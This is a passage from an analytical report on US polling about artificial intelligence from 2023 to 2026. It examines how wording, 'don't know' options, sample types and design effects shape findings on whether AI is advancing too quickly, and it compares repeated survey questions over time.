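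Smaller changes in wording have had modest effects. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a pause on some kinds of AI development in three ways, one of which included a short statement against the idea. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, reported that support was between 58% and 61% in all three. It then ran its own poll of 2,444 adults with more neutral wording. The new question described the signatories of the open letter as "some" technology leaders, while one of YouGov's versions had put their number at more than 1,000. It also included a brief description of the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

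Support for the pause was lower in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's partly because of people who stayed neutral. Among those who took a side, 67% supported the pause in Rethink Priorities' poll and about 74% in YouGov's version with the opposing statement. The remaining 7-point gap could reflect the wording or Rethink Priorities' sample, which came from Prolific.

The description of the technology may affect answers more than the description of the policy. Early in 2023, Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more good or harm, and described it as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and with more answer options, and found 48% for good, 31% for harm and 19% for an even balance. Among people who took a side,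 most expected harm in the Monmouth poll and good in the Rethink Priorities poll. Different samples may have contributed, but Monmouth's description also sounds like science fiction, which may have influenced the answers.

Answers vary this much partly because few people had a settled opinion in 2023. In one survey from that year listed by AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. In another, which framed the question differently, the median was 15%.

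The share of people who appear to have an opinion also depends on whether pollsters offer a "no opinion" answer. Schuman and Presser found that when interviewers explicitly offered one, typically about a fifth of respondents moved to it from a substantive answer. In the AI polls that offered such an answer to questions about pace, 11% to 19% of respondents chose it.

### Who answered

Pew Research Center checked opt-in samples and probability panels against reliable figures, mostly from government surveys, for 28 characteristics. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 points for the probability panels. Opinions have no official figures to check against, so errors on AI questions could be larger or smaller. But two polls could easily differ by 5 points just because they used different kinds of sample.

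The difference seems to be smaller on the pace question. YouGov's opt-in panel came within 2 points of Pew's probability panel in late May, and in July it matched the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Because the wording was so similar, the 15-point gap in support must come mainly from the sample or from the three months between the polls. The Sentience Institute's 2024 comparison found that Prolific respondents were less wary of AI than other online respondents, so using Prolific should have lowered support in the Rethink Priorities poll.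 A real change of opinion after the release of GPT-4 is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the gap.

A few respondents also answer carelessly or as a joke. AI Impacts suspects that this is fairly common in surveys on AI, since between 6% and 22% of people told three pollsters in 2023 that AI was already smarter than humans. A percentage point or two of careless answers barely affects a majority of 63%, but it could account for all the "too slowly" answers in the Pew and YouGov polls, which is another reason not to rely heavily on ratios like 32 to 1.

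### Testing the fall from 71% to 65%

In early May 2026, 71% of respondents to an *Economist*/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, and three weeks later 65% did. A significance test shows how likely chance alone would be to produce such a gap. The formula for two proportions is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*d* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes, *p* is the share in both samples combined, and *d* is the design effect. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A *z* above 1.96 counts as significant at the usual 95% level.

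For these polls, *p*₁ is 0.71, *n*₁ is 1,549, *p*₂ is 0.65 and *n*₂ is 1,604. The combined share is 0.679. With no design effect (*d* = 1), the value under the square root is 0.679 × 0.321 × 0.00127, or about 0.000276. The root is 0.0166, and 0.06 divided by 0.0166 is 3.6.

That assumes simple random sampling, which YouGov does not use. Weighting gave Quinnipiac's poll a design effect of about 1.6, and Annenberg reports 1.67 for its summer survey. YouGov's published margins of 3.5 points imply a design effect of about 2.

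| Design effect | Standard error | *z* | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple random sample) | 1.7 points | 3.6 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1.6 | 2.1 points | 2.9 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 2.6 | 1 in 100 |

The fall is statistically significant in all three cases, though only just if rounding has turned a true gap of 5 points into 6. But the test rules out only chance, so the fall could still come from a change in the question rather than a change in opinion. YouGov had changed the question, most importantly by adding a "don't know" option.

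Excluding the "don't know" answers changes the shares to 71% and 74%, which turns the fall into a rise of about 3 points. With a design effect of 2, *z* is 1.2, well short of significance. The same two polls can therefore show either a significant fall in worry or an insignificant rise, depending on how the analyst treats the "don't know" answers, which make up 12% of one sample.

The July poll allows a fairer test because it offered the same answer options as the late May poll, and YouGov probably repeated the question. The share answering "too quickly" fell from 65% to 63%. With design effects based on YouGov's published margins of error, *z* is about 0.8, so chance could easily account for the difference. Two polls of this size could detect a change of about 5 points but would probably have missed a smaller shift over those eight weeks.

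The party figures moved more. The share saying "too quickly" fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and from 71% to 68% among Democrats, but rose from 59% to 65% among independents. If Republicans made up a third of each sample, the margin of error on their 10-point fall is about 8 points. With three groups, one such result isn't strong evidence. Still, the party gap was already 12 points in July, compared with the 22 points AP-NORC found in late September, so Republicans may have started to move before President Trump objected to the companies' calls for a slowdown.

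### Questions that pollsters repeated

The table lists questions that pollsters asked at least twice in the same or almost the same words, with results in per cent.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing or restricting AI** | | | |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65 (late May 2026) | 63 (July 2026) | −2 |
| AIPI: good if AI progress was "stopped or significantly slowed" | 62 (July 2023) | 50 (May 2024) | −12 |
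| AIPI: mandatory standards over no regulation | 81 (January 2026) | 78 (June 2026) | −3 |
| AIPI: mandatory standards over a ban | 64 (January 2026) | 66 (June 2026) | +2 |
| AIPI: a ban over no regulation | 62 (January 2026) | 63 (June 2026) | +1 |
| Sentience Institute: ban on sentient AI | 58 (2021) | 66 (2024) | +8 |
| **Regulation** | | | |
| Quinnipiac University: government not doing enough | 69 (April 2025) | 74 (March 2026) | +5 |
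| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65 (February–March 2026) | 68 (June–July 2026) | +3 |
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling: confidence in federal regulation | 39 (2023) | 36 (2026) | −3 |
| **Effects of AI** | | | |
| Gallup and Bentley: more harm than good | 31 (2025) | 39 (2026) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | 44 (April 2025) | 55 (March 2026) | +11 |
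| Quinnipiac University: fewer job opportunities | 56 (April 2025) | 70 (March 2026) | +14 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative for the US | 42 (February–March 2026) | 40 (June–July 2026) | −2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: opposed to local data centres | 49 (February–March 2026) | 61 (June–July 2026) | +12 |

Only the first row repeats a question about pace, and it covers just two months. The 12-point fall in AIPI's second row is the largest change in the first group, but AIPI's switch to a different sample may explain part of it.

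The fall from 39% to 36% on Fox's question is within the margin of error, which would be more than 4 points for the difference between two polls of about 1,000 voters each. It therefore doesn't support RealClearPolling's description of the change as evidence that people increasingly doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

### The public mood and the pace of AI

People's general feelings about AI have changed more, but not in one direction. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025. The first figure is only roughly comparable with the rest because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer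 programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center 2025).

General concern jumped in Pew's series during the same months as the polls that produced the 39-point gap. Public First interviewed people in March 2023 and AIPI in July, so some of the difference between their results may reflect the same change in opinion. If support for slowing AI rose as much as general concern, timing would explain up to 14 of the 39 points. It can't explain the gap between AIPI's 72% and the AIMS survey's 49%, because the Sentience Institute was still interviewing people for AIMS in July.

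In the surveys by Gallup and Bentley, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and returned to 39% in 2026. A comparison that starts in 2025 therefore shows growing pessimism, even though the 2026 figure is about the same as in 2023. Adults under 30 did become more negative over the full period, from 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. That makes it less surprising that AP-NORC found more worry about the pace of AI among young adults than among older ones.

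Quinnipiac's figures confirm that the mood worsened between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% to 55%, but this slightly overstates the change because the share giving no answer fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who did answer, "more harm" rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%. Worries about work grew more quickly. The share of employed adults at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

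These series complicate the case that more people think AI is developing too fast than in 2023, which rests on the 14-point difference between the AIMS survey and Pew's poll. If alarm about AI had grown that much, one might expect the Gallup and Bentley figure for 2026 to be well above its 2023 level, but it isn't. One explanation is that people judge pace separately from harm, and after three years of rapid improvement they may find the speed unsettling without expecting more harm than before. Another is that the AIMS survey's sample or wording understated how many people thought AI was developing too fast. A 6-point error, which is typical for an opt-in sample, would account for less than half of the difference, so a real rise still seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

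General feelings about AI are a poor guide to opinion on specific AI issues, as Annenberg's 2026 figures illustrate. Among people the centre interviewed in both late winter and summer, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points, give or take 3.6. Over the same four months, the share of them who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

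Interviewing the same people twice also shows how loosely they hold their views. The correlation between a person's answers in the two surveys was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Many people therefore changed their answers on the country question even though the total barely moved. Something similar may be true of pace. If so, YouGov's 63% in July were not all the same kind of people as its 65% in late May, and many people could be changing their answers while the majority stays steady.
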